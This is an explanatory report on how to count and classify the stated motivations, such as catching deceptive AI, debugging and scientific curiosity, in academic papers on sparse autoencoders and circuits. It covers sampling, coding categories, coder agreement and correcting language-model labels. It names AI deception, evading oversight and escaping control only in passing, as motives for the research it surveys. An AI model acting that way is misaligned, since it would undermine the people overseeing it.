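# Stated motivations and safety framing in academic papers on sparse autoencoders and circuits

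## What these papers study and why their stated reasons matter

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that explains a model's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and computations. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and produces a probability for every possible next word. Engineers can read every one of those numbers, but it is much harder to work out what they represent, because training, rather than a programmer, determined how the model computes them.

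Much of the work since 2023 involves training sparse autoencoders or looking for circuits. Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into many pieces that a person can sometimes interpret one at a time. Circuits are small sets of components that together carry out one behaviour. Researchers give different reasons for studying them. Some want to catch AI systems that deceive their users, some want to debug a product or satisfy a regulator, and some simply want to know how models work. Judging whether a paper's experiments bear on its stated reason takes some knowledge of the methods.

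### What a sparse autoencoder does

A single neuron, which is one number in a layer's list, is often hard to interpret, even though it is the obvious place to start reading a network. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a report from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) presents as a hypothesis about compression. Under this hypothesis, the network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each one over several neurons and lets them overlap. In this account, a feature is one direction in the model's internal activity, meaning a fixed mixture of neurons, and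 researchers often give it a human-readable label.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network for undoing the mixture. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use a version simple enough to write out in full. Let x be the list of activations at one point in the language model; in the smaller of the two models they mainly studied, it holds 512 numbers. The encoder multiplies x by a learned matrix M, adds a learned bias b and sets every negative result to zero:

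c = ReLU(Mx + b)

Each entry of c is the strength of one feature. The decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the feature directions f, each weighted by its strength:

x̂ = Mᵀc = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Training adjusts M and b to make the following quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared error of the copy. The right-hand term is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by α, a number the researchers pick. A larger α leaves fewer features active and makes the copy less accurate.

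A toy case shows why the penalty matters. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary holds three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild x exactly from 3 units of (1, 0) plus 4 units of (0, 1), or from 5 units of (0.6, 0.8) alone. The copying error is zero either way, but the penalty is 7α with two active features and 5α with one, so training favours using one. Real dictionaries are much bigger. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the run they examined most closely, and into 131,072 in their largest.

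Cunningham and colleagues show a feature that is active only on apostrophes. Subtracting it mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s", as expected of an apostrophe detector. To grade features in bulk, they had a language model describe each one from sample passages, then use that description to predict where the feature would be active in other passages. A feature's interpretability score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. Among the first five features in one layer, "the letter W and words beginning with w" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning that label failed to predict the feature's activity. On average, the SAE features scored well above those from older methods in early layers, but this advantage had nearly disappeared by the final layer.

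Researchers now dispute whether neurons mix unrelated concepts as much as this work assumes. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread its classic evidence for superposition. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, then found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. The evidence is mixed, though. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but more neurons overall. The largest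 Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Some researchers now pursue the same aims without sparse autoencoders, so counting papers by searching for "sparse autoencoder" may miss their work.

### What a circuit is

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out one behaviour. Circuit discovery is the search for such a subset, usually by altering components and measuring the effect on the output.

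In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a task that later papers reuse. They gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of over 100,000 such sentences. They found that its method resembles listing the names, striking out any that occurs twice and giving the one left over. The model does this with attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared and pass a signal to other heads, which steer attention away from "John". Another group, the Name Mover Heads, then copies "Mary" to the output. The circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 heads.

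The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the output. For each head, they ran the model on a Mary-and-John sentence but swapped in that head's activity from a sentence with three unrelated names, then measured how far the preference for "Mary" fell. A big fall meant that the head mattered. They then searched in the same way for the heads that feed those heads, back towards the input. Next, they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity to test whether the circuit alone could do the task as well as the full model, which they call faithfulness. They also checked whether the circuit left out anything the model uses for the task and whether it contained anything irrelevant. The circuit did well compared with a simpler candidate but failed their hardest tests. Certain backup heads copied the name only when the usual ones were switched off, so which heads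 count as part of the circuit depends partly on which ones are switched off in the experiment.

The features that SAEs find can serve as the parts of a circuit. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin".

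### Topic, motivation, claim and test

A paper's topic, stated motivation, claims and tests are easy to mix up. The topic is what the authors study. The stated motivation is the reason they give in print for why the work matters, whatever they privately think. The claims are what they say they have shown, and the tests are what they measured.

Cunningham and colleagues study SAEs trained on small language models. In their opening paragraph, they mention the risk that future AI systems might deceive humans, and they present mechanistic interpretability as a way to reduce such risks. They claim that SAE features are easier to interpret than the alternatives and locate the model's name-completing behaviour more precisely. To test this, they score the features' interpretability, examine some single features closely, and count how many features they have to edit before the model switches from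 one name to another. They do not test a deceptive model. Starting with simpler features is reasonable, since a tool that fails on apostrophes will not work on deception either. But a reader who sees "deceive" in the introduction and classifies the paper as an experiment on deception has confused its motivation with its tests. A reader who stops at the abstract will miss that motivation, because the abstract mentions transparency and steerability but not deception.

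A paper's topic also doesn't show whether it tests a safety use. Shone and Dunlap published two posts on neurons on the same day. In Part 1, they ask how neurons work. Only the second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests safety uses, by measuring whether neurons can detect harmful text, steer a model's behaviour and help an auditor find behaviours that someone has hidden in a model.

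### Two communities and one word

Safety was part of this work early on. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in a series of OpenAI posts that began in 2020. The posts studied image classifiers, and Olah wanted to distinguish circuit work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a decision. Researchers from that project moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. Their framework paper of that year presents reverse engineering as a way to explain current safety problems and perhaps to anticipate those of future models, in a passage quoted at length in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). Wang and most of Wang's co-authors worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Cunningham and colleagues listed the Bristol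 AI Safety Centre, Apollo Research and MATS, a programme that trains newcomers in alignment research, among their affiliations.

Language researchers were studying the internals of models before any of these groups. They published studies of linguistic structure in neural networks from 2016, held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018 and had an interpretability track at their main conference by 2020. They studied single neurons and attention patterns, and they trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information out of a model's internal state. The mathematics of the SAE also came from outside safety research. Cunningham and colleagues cite sparse dictionary learning from 1997, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list work on sparse encodings of language from 2018 onwards.

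According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers brought a new culture to language model research more than a new method. Many came from outside the field, drawn by the argument that AI posed an existential risk that deeper understanding could reduce. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, so a count of conference papers will miss much of the early work. Some in the alignment community opposed publication altogether because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. When the newcomers began publishing at conferences, language researchers complained that they were reinventing old tools. Amodei, on the other side, complains about cultural resistance in academia and mentions reports, which he does not vouch for, that ICML rejected a popular workshop on a pretext.

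The word "mechanistic" has become part of this dispute, and Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of it. In the narrow technical use, research is mechanistic if it finds causal mechanisms inside the network. Their example is a model that, given "ABABA", predicts "B" because some attention heads locate an earlier "A" and what came after it. Comparing inputs with outputs does not qualify, nor does finding only a correlation between a feature and a kind of text. The broad technical use covers any description of a model's internals, causal or not. The narrow cultural use covers papers from the community that formed around this work and AI alignment. The broad cultural use covers all AI interpretability research, since the older interpretability community has largely adopted the label too. The label can be applied oddly, as when Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, wrote a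 popular 2022 guide that classed swapping activations between runs as mechanistic but classed the paper it credited with the technique as non-mechanistic.

The choice among these uses of the term can determine the result of a count of motives. Someone who samples by community will find many safety motives, because authors in that community often came to the subject through alignment. Bereska and Gavves distinguish the field partly by its "strong motivation towards AI safety". Taken literally, that would make nearly 100% of papers safety-motivated by definition. A sample based on the broad technical use would include probing studies and work on grammar, and the share would presumably be lower.

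### Several reasons at once

Even within a fixed sample, a single text can give many reasons for studying interpretability. Amodei's essay starts with deception and power-seeking by AI systems, then discusses misuse, since looking inside a model might help block tricks that get it to reveal dangerous knowledge. He also cites mortgage decisions, which the law requires lenders to be able to explain, and models of DNA and proteins whose predictions biologists cannot yet interpret. He raises the welfare of AI systems and says that Anthropic hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. A coder who had to pick one label could defend "alignment" because the essay emphasizes it most, but that label would leave out most of these reasons.

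Academic papers also combine safety with other motivations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September, has contributors from AI companies, safety organisations and universities. They want to monitor AI systems, control them and predict their behaviour, but they also want the scientific knowledge for its own sake. They connect the field to the EU's AI Act, European data protection law and legal liability. Such a range is to be expected from so many authors, but even the short introduction to Wang and colleagues' paper on how a language model completes sentences about Mary and John mentions safe deployment, fixing model errors and understanding emergent behaviour.

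Stated reasons also change over time. In the December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and seven co-authors announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering towards directly solving problems on the way to safe advanced AI. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic from a long-term effort to understand networks fully towards work likely to affect safety practice immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A tally of papers from 2023 and 2024 is therefore a poor guide to these teams' current work.

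### Who needs the answer

Funders have the most direct interest in these stated reasons. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities in the effective altruism movement have given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and that money and attention give researchers an incentive to adopt the label. The same incentive might lead researchers to mention deception in an introduction, so a funder paying for better oversight of AI would do well to look at what the grantees measured. Peer reviewers face the same gap between stated motivation and measurement in individual papers, and Sharkey and colleagues themselves warn that safety-motivated work often relies on toy tasks.

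People who estimate how much AI safety research exists also need a rule for what to count. Anthropic's *Research* page describes its interpretability team as studying how language models work "as a foundation for AI safety" and lists 35 posts under that heading, and an analyst must decide whether all 35 belong in the total. Consider a hypothetical year with 100 SAE papers, of which 40 name alignment or deception as a reason and 10 run an experiment on either. An analyst could report 100, 40 or 10 safety papers, depending on whether the rule classifies papers by their topic, their stated motivation or the experiments they run.

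## Choosing the papers and classifying their reasons

Counting these reasons means choosing the papers, deciding which parts to read, sorting the reasons into categories and checking that a second reader would sort them the same way. Each step involves judgement calls, some of which can halve the final count.

### Drawing the sample

It helps to start by defining the papers to be counted in one sentence, such as "accepted main-track papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2023 to 2026, whose authors train a sparse autoencoder or search for a circuit". These three are the leading general conferences in machine learning.

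The choice of venues determines how much of each research community's work is in the sample. It is safer to report each year separately, because the field keeps growing and a pooled figure for 2023 to 2026 would mostly describe the later years. Pooling also hides changes of direction like those at Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

A study needs a saved and dated list of papers even when the conference is over, because the list can still change. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) used 1,898 papers from NeurIPS 2020, after one had disappeared from the conference website. *Adversarial for Good?* (2021), a study of research on attacks against machine learning models, started from 1,918 papers at the same conference.

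Another choice is between accepted papers and submissions. Submissions show what authors wrote in the hope of being accepted, before reviewers had any influence. Most conferences publish only what they accept, but ICLR also releases the papers it rejects, and *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) drew on 8,485 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. But submissions include a lot of repetitive work. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues complain of "thinly sliced contributions", where someone submits many small variations on one theme, and they think generative AI has made this worse. If a group submits five variations with much the same introduction, its motives are counted five times.

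Pooling submissions from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, a small meeting attached to a larger conference and devoted to this subject, would weight the sample heavily toward 2026. The workshop received 143 submissions at ICML 2024, 320 at NeurIPS 2025 and 801 at ICML 2026, so 63% of the pooled papers would come from the last edition. That edition also had an unusual mix of authors. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. Submissions from people who were first author on more than one paper rose from about 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six.

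The workshop's program chairs ran every submission through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Papers by solo authors and repeat first authors contained more AI-written text than average. The chairs also read hundreds of abstracts, and often could not tell after three readings what a paper was claiming, which suggests that its motive may be hard to classify too. They rejected 59 of the 801 submissions in 2026 without review. Over 90% of the spotlight papers, which the workshop chose as its best, had less than a quarter of their text flagged, while the rejected papers had the most. The writing in the workshop's submissions as a whole therefore differs considerably from the writing in its spotlights.

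Pangram detects only a style of writing, and the chairs did not classify motives, so any claim that AI-written introductions mention safety more or less often than human ones is a guess. But if language models tend to produce a stock explanation of why interpretability matters, a count of the reasons given in 2026 submissions will partly measure that tendency.

Restricting the sample to accepted workshop papers only partly solves this. The 2026 edition had room for about 200 posters at the venue, and the chairs added virtual posters to avoid rejecting decent papers for lack of space, so acceptance meant something different than it had in 2024. The reviewing had also changed, and half of the 2026 reviews contained at least one flagged passage. Among 24 heavily AI-written papers that received both AI-written and human reviews, recommendation scores were on average 1.38 points higher in the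 AI-written reviews. A main count should probably include only accepted main-track papers, with workshop papers reported separately.

Finding the right papers within a venue usually starts with keywords. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied papers on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before its answer. They took the 1,000 most recent papers of at least eight pages whose abstracts contained "chain-of-thought", "CoT" or "chain-based reasoning". Anyone can repeat such a search, but it works less well for circuits, because the word also matches papers on electronics and quantum computing.

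A keyword search can also return papers that share only a term with the topic. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose a new kind of sparse autoencoder and test it on synthetic data, images, text embeddings and a language model's activations. They state in a footnote that explaining language models is well outside the scope of their work. Whether the paper belongs in the sample depends on whether we are counting papers on sparse autoencoders or papers on mechanistic interpretability.

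A language model can find relevant papers that lack the keywords, such as those on single neurons, by judging abstracts against a written definition. The definition should mention only methods, so that a paper isn't more likely to be included because it mentions AI safety. A reasonable procedure is to search with broad keywords, have a person or a model apply the definition, and then read some of the rejected papers to check for any that were wrongly excluded.

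The result also depends on which set of papers one starts from. Barez and colleagues found that 21.7% of their chain-of-thought papers relied on the written reasoning as a true account of what the model computed. They then started from 276 papers with interpretability as a central goal and found that 101 of them, about 37%, used chain-of-thought as part of the method or as the interpretability tool itself. These two percentages measure different things. Likewise, the share of sparse autoencoder papers that mention alignment is easy to confuse with the share of alignment papers that use sparse autoencoders.

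Some researchers deliberately choose influential papers instead of a random sample. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read the 100 most highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, because influential papers both reflect and shape what a field values. That sample suited their close reading, but a similar one would be wrong for calculating a percentage that describes ordinary papers, since the most cited papers on sparse autoencoders presumably come from a few well-known groups.

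### How many papers to read

The usual formula for a random sample is

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here p is the share one expects to find, e is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Nobody knows p in advance, so the cautious choice is 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of 5 percentage points:

n = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025 ≈ 384.2, so 385 papers

This assumes that the sample is a small part of a very large field. If only N = 600 papers meet the definition, a correction applies:

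n = 384.2 / (1 + 383.2 / 600) ≈ 234.4, so 235 papers

A sample of 100 papers from a large field gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 20% from 60% but not 35% from 45%. The margin is wider for subgroups. If 80 of the papers come from authors with ties to safety organisations, the share within that group has a margin of about 11 points, and the comparison with the other 20 papers is even less certain.

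These margins cover only random sampling error and are calculated as if the papers were independent of each other. Ten papers from one laboratory with a shared house style provide less information than ten independent papers would. A larger sample also doesn't correct for coders misreading the papers.

### Which passages to read

Researchers use abstracts because they are short, free and easy to collect. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) analyzes only abstracts and proposes introductions and full papers as a next step. Introductions matter for studying motives because some authors, like Cunningham and colleagues, mention deception only there. Birhane and colleagues read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, and found that the vast majority of references to real-world uses were in the introduction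 and that authors rarely returned to them afterwards.

Counting only the reasons given in abstracts will probably produce too low a count, while including introductions will add many reasons that authors mention once and then drop. The second problem is easier to handle because the coder can record where each reason appears. A reason that appears in both the abstract and the conclusion is more likely to be the paper's purpose than one that appears only in the second sentence of the introduction.

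Impact statements need separate treatment because a conference may require them. ICML's 2025 rules require one for every paper except position papers, where it is optional, and don't count it toward the main paper's eight-page limit. A sentence about safety in the introduction therefore takes up space that could have gone to results, while one in the impact statement does not.

Lu and colleagues' abstract and introduction are about technical weaknesses in existing autoencoders, and their experiments measure how few dimensions a model needs and how accurately it copies its input. In the impact statement, after the conclusion, they write that nothing specific to their work stands out as a notable risk, and that greater transparency about model behaviour at least reduces the risk of inadvertent misuse. A coder could correctly record either an aim of improving a method or a safety motive, depending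 on whether they read past the conclusion. The impact statement should have its own column, so that readers can see the result with and without it. Otherwise, ICML papers could look more concerned with safety than ICLR papers only because ICML asks for an impact statement.

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to discuss its possible good and bad effects on society. Studies of these statements give some idea of what authors write when they have to write something. Ashurst and colleagues collected all of the statements and found that they averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. In about 10% of the papers, the authors effectively opted out, for example by writing that the question did not apply to them. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Authors used words meaning "positive" more often than words meaning "negative" (4.6 versus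 3.6 times per statement).

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, classified the contents of 300 of these statements by hand. Efficiency came up in 30% of them, robustness or reliability in 21.3% and interpretability in 10.3%. Their table of eleven kinds of impact did not include alignment or loss of control. Some researchers used wording provided by the conference to declare that their work had no foreseeable societal consequence.

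These figures cover all of machine learning three years before the current wave of sparse autoencoder papers began, so they are not a baseline for those papers. They do suggest that the wording of the instructions influences the answers. When interpretability came up, authors mentioned bias, fairness, trust and debugging, though they might write about alignment now.

NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021. The current version includes a question about whether a paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) answers yes and points to its introduction, its discussion section and a full impact statement in an appendix. Such an answer contains no motive to code, so the coder can use it only to find the relevant passages.

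### Six reasons

Six categories cover most of what authors in this field give as their reason.

| Reason | What the authors hope the work will help with |
|---|---|
| Misalignment | Catching or preventing AI systems that deceive people, pursue the wrong goals, evade oversight or escape control |
| General safety | Making models safer or more reliable, or preventing harm, with no mention of misalignment |
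| Explanation and trust | Giving users, regulators or people affected by a decision an account of how the model reached it |
| Debugging and behaviour control | Finding and fixing faults, editing what a model knows or steering what it does |
| Scientific understanding | Learning how neural networks work, or learning about the things they model, such as proteins |
| Method improvement only | Repairing a technical weakness in an existing method, with no further reason given |

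A paper can have several of the first five reasons. The last applies only when none of those five does, because nearly every paper improves some method. Wang and colleagues' introduction would get three codes: general safety, debugging and scientific understanding.

Each paper also gets one main reason. Barez and colleagues have a useful test of whether interpretability matters to a paper's substance, which is to delete every word about it and see whether any contribution, method, experiment or conclusion changes. A similar test for motives is to delete the sentences that give one reason and see whether the authors have still explained why their work matters. If they have, the deleted reason was probably not the main one. When the test doesn't single out one reason, the coder can choose the one in the abstract or, if that doesn't settle it, the one that gets the most space in the introduction.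 If neither settles it, recording "no main reason" is better than choosing at random.

The difficult cases mostly come from words that mean different things to different people. The wordings below are invented, but typical.

| Wording | Code |
|---|---|
| "Transparency is essential in safety-critical fields such as medicine" | General safety, plus explanation and trust |
| "Our method may one day help detect deceptive models", once, in the last paragraph | Misalignment, but not as the main reason |
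| "Interpretability is vital for AI safety", with nothing more | General safety |
| "Our features align with human concepts" | None |
| "Earlier work used sparse autoencoders to study deception" | None |
| "We can control the sentiment of the output" | Debugging and behaviour control |
| "Humans may lose control of advanced AI" | Misalignment |
| "This could help block attempts to misuse the model" | General safety |

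"Safety-critical" usually refers to medicine, driving or aviation, where the worry is that a model will make a mistake, so the term doesn't indicate concern about a model that works against its users. A single closing sentence on alignment is harder to classify. Leaving it out would discard a stated reason, but treating it as equal to a full page of argument would give it too much weight. Recording it as a secondary reason lets the researcher publish two figures, one for papers that mention misalignment at all and one for papers that give it as their main reason. If those figures are 40% and 12%, the study's abstract should report both.

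An author from the alignment community may well use "AI safety" on its own to mean alignment, in which case coding it as general safety undercounts misalignment. The alternative is to guess the meaning from the authors' names, but that would spoil any later comparison of motives between groups of authors. This choice does not affect the sum of the two categories, which measures safety framing as a whole.

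*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of methods for explaining language models after training, divides the motives for interpretability into ethics, safety, accountability and scientific understanding. Its accountability category is close to our "explanation and trust". It covers the need to explain why a model failed, which European data protection law and banking rules may require. The survey defines safety as a model performing within expectations once people are using it, which we classify as "general safety".

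Madsen and colleagues have no separate category for models that deceive their overseers, which is understandable for a survey from 2021. They also put debugging under scientific understanding, because they hold that the same kinds of explanation serve both. That may be true, but an engineer who wants to repair a product and a scientist who wants to know how it works have different reasons, so a count that used this scheme would classify many engineering reasons as scientific.

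Searching for "align" can mislead. Their definition of ethics, for example, requires a model's behaviour to be "aligned with common ethical and moral values", and the example they discuss is discrimination. Under the six categories, discrimination is a harm, so it falls under general safety. Some readers will object that fairness and safety are separate subjects with separate literatures. The simplest answer is to tag the fairness papers within the category so that those readers can exclude them.

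Birhane and colleagues examined how well authors connect their project to a need in society. In 68% of the papers they studied, the authors mentioned no such need. In 17% the authors stated one without explaining the connection, in 11% they somewhat justified it, and in 4% they did so rigorously. A study could therefore report the share of papers with a social purpose as 32%, counting every mention of a need, or as 15%, counting only those with some justification.

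The same scale would work for misalignment. A paper whose authors write that sparse autoencoders "may help with alignment" belongs at the second level, and one whose authors explain which failure they want to catch, and how a feature would reveal it, belongs higher. Birhane and colleagues gave a discussion of negative impacts the top grade if it was as detailed as technical discussions usually are, whether or not it convinced them. That rule is sensible for motives too, since coders should arrive at the same label whether they think alignment research is misguided or do it for a living. The scale measures only the authors' argument, so how closely their experiments test it needs a separate grade.

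### Whether two coders agree

Coders usually develop their rules on a small batch before applying them to the rest. Birhane and colleagues discussed 10 randomly chosen papers until they agreed completely, then annotated the full set. The coders for *Adversarial for Good?* developed their list of values on the 16 spotlight papers in their sample of 91, then recoded those papers independently.

The standard check is to have two people code the same papers without consulting each other. Suppose that they decide whether each of 100 papers has a misalignment motive. Both say yes to 30 papers and both say no to 50. The first coder alone says yes to 12, and the second alone says yes to 8. They agree on 80%, which sounds good, but some of that agreement would arise even if they were guessing. Cohen's kappa removes it:

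κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first coder said yes to 42 papers and the second to 38. If they had handed out these labels at random, both would have said yes 0.42 × 0.38 = 16.0% of the time and no 0.58 × 0.62 = 36.0% of the time, for a chance agreement of 51.9%. This gives

κ = (0.80 − 0.519) / (1 − 0.519) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The labels researchers give to the values in between are somewhat arbitrary. Birhane and colleagues call 0.45 moderate and 0.60 substantial, and an earlier account of the study in *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) calls 0.61 substantial. The two coders' kappa of 0.58 is close to substantial, though they disagree about one paper in five.

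Kappa matters most when a motive is rare. Suppose instead that both coders say yes to 5 papers and no to 75, and each says yes to 10 that the other rejects. They still agree on 80%, but kappa falls to 0.22, because two coders who usually say no would agree on most papers by chance. Birhane and colleagues' results show a milder version of this effect. Their paired annotators agreed 87.0% of the time on which values a sentence expressed, but their kappa for the values in each paper was 0.45. Kappa was higher on the simpler scales, at 0.60 for how well authors justified a societal need and 0.79 for whether they discussed possible harms.

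In the example with 100 papers, the two coders would report nearly the same overall percentage, 42% and 38%, because their disagreements mostly cancel out. The overall percentage is therefore more reliable than the labels on individual papers. The disagreements matter little to a reader who wants only the percentage, but they are a problem for anyone who asks which authors have the motive, since that depends on labeling each paper correctly.

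Borderline papers also make a count uncertain, and researchers can report that uncertainty directly. When Ashurst and colleagues identified authors who had opted out of the impact statement, they treated every statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. They found 74 ambiguous and counted 45 of those as opt-outs. Their figure of 10% would have been about 7% if they had counted none of the ambiguous statements as opt-outs, and about 11% if they had counted all of them. A count of motives could easily include a similar range.

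### Language models as coders

Reading 385 introductions twice takes a person weeks, while a language model can do it in an afternoon. Birhane and colleagues tried automatic labelling and advised against it because keyword searches and simple classifiers missed new values and skewed the results towards values that are easy to spot. Today's language models interpret text far better than those classifiers, but they can make a similar mistake.

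Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort the 1,000 papers they studied into five levels. At level 0, the authors don't claim that chain-of-thought makes a model interpretable. At level 1, the claim is only rhetoric, and at level 2, the authors show the reasoning to people as an explanation. At level 3, part of the method depends on the reasoning accurately describing the model's computation, and at level 4, a safety or deployment argument depends on this. The 21.7% figure is the share of papers at levels 3 and 4.

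Several features of the procedure are worth copying. GPT-4o was instructed to judge only from the text it was given, to choose the more conservative label when in doubt, and to support each label with exact quotations, which a program can check against the paper. It was also asked which of the paper's claims would become false if someone proved that a model's written reasoning does not reflect its computation.

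GPT-4o received only excerpts from each paper, up to 12,000 characters in total: the abstract, the opening of the introduction, the discussion or conclusion, the limitations, and a little context around every sentence with a word like "interpretability" or "transparency". This saves money, but the words most likely to mislead the model appear more often in the excerpts than in the full paper.

Barez and colleagues then classified 100 random papers by hand, without looking at GPT-4o's labels. Their labels were within one level of GPT-4o's for 80.0% of the papers. This is a lenient standard, because a paper labeled level 2 by one and level 3 by the other counts as an agreement, even though the headline figure depends on the boundary between those two levels. The false positive rate, the share of papers labeled level 0 or 1 by hand that GPT-4o labeled level 3 or 4, was 14.3%.

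Most of the disagreements were over papers that used chain-of-thought inside a method, for instance as a training signal, and made no claim about interpretability. These papers could still contain words such as "explanation", "monitor" and "audit", and GPT-4o tended to infer such a claim from those words. Of the 10 papers it wrongly placed at the top two levels, the human annotator had put 9 at level 0.

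The same error could affect a count of misalignment motives, because "monitor", "audit", "oversight" and "control" all have everyday technical meanings. For example, monitoring reconstruction error during training has nothing to do with deceptive AI. The instructions for the labelling model should include such examples. Newer models may need them less than GPT-4o did, but we can't know without checking the labels by hand.

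The check also makes it possible to correct the total. Suppose that a labelling model finds a misalignment motive in 40% of papers. On papers that people have coded by hand, it catches 90% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 85% of the others (its specificity). Then

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

true share = (0.40 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.75 ≈ 33%

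Suppose 100 of 300 papers have the motive. The model finds 90 of them and wrongly adds 30 of the other 200, so it counts 120 papers, or 40%. The false alarms outnumber the misses because more papers lack the motive than have it, even though the model classifies most papers in both groups correctly.

The correction can be large for a rarer category. With Barez and colleagues' false positive rate of 14.3%, the formula would reduce their headline figure from 21.7% to about 9% if GPT-4o missed no real cases, and to about 11% if it missed one in five. These estimates are rough because the false positive rate comes from a small check and leaves out the papers that the annotator put at level 2. Still, the headline figure seems likely to be too high.

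The size of the check limits how precise the corrected share can be. In the example with a true share of 33%, a check on 100 papers would include about 67 without the motive, enough to estimate the specificity to within about 9 percentage points. Even if the sensitivity is exactly right, that margin of error means the corrected share could be anywhere from about 25% to 40%. A check on 400 papers would narrow this to roughly 29% to 37%, but coding 400 randomly chosen papers by hand would give an estimate about that precise without using the language model.

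## How often safety is named: the existing counts

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often papers on sparse autoencoders or circuits give alignment, deception or oversight as their motivation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that AI safety motivates many studies in the field, and they cite three papers as examples. They also name two other motives: scientific curiosity and the hope of learning things from a model that its developers never knew, such as new ideas in chess or Go. They give no figures for how common any of these motives is.

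Several counts are related to how often papers give safety as a motive, but none of them measures it directly. Most sort papers by topic, and one records the contributions claimed in papers. Used as estimates of motives, these counts could be too high or too low, depending on how the researchers chose papers and defined categories.

### Sparse autoencoder studies by topic

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) made the only one of these counts restricted to sparse autoencoders, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They collected 199 records in a search that ran up to 12 October 2026, merged duplicates, and kept the 138 studies that fitted their scope, mostly on language models. They gave each study one primary topic, the subject of its central contribution.

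| Primary topic | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for studying features | 33 | 24% |
| Design of the autoencoder's dictionary | 28 | 20% |
| Circuits and reasoning | 20 | 14% |
| Safety and alignment | 17 | 12% |
| Knowledge and retrieval | 12 | 9% |
| Speech, images and other media | 12 | 9% |
| Linguistic structure | 8 | 6% |
| Text analysis | 8 | 6% |

The share of studies that name safety has barely changed. It was 11% in 2024 (2 of 18), 11% in 2025 (6 of 53) and 14% in 2026 (9 of 66).

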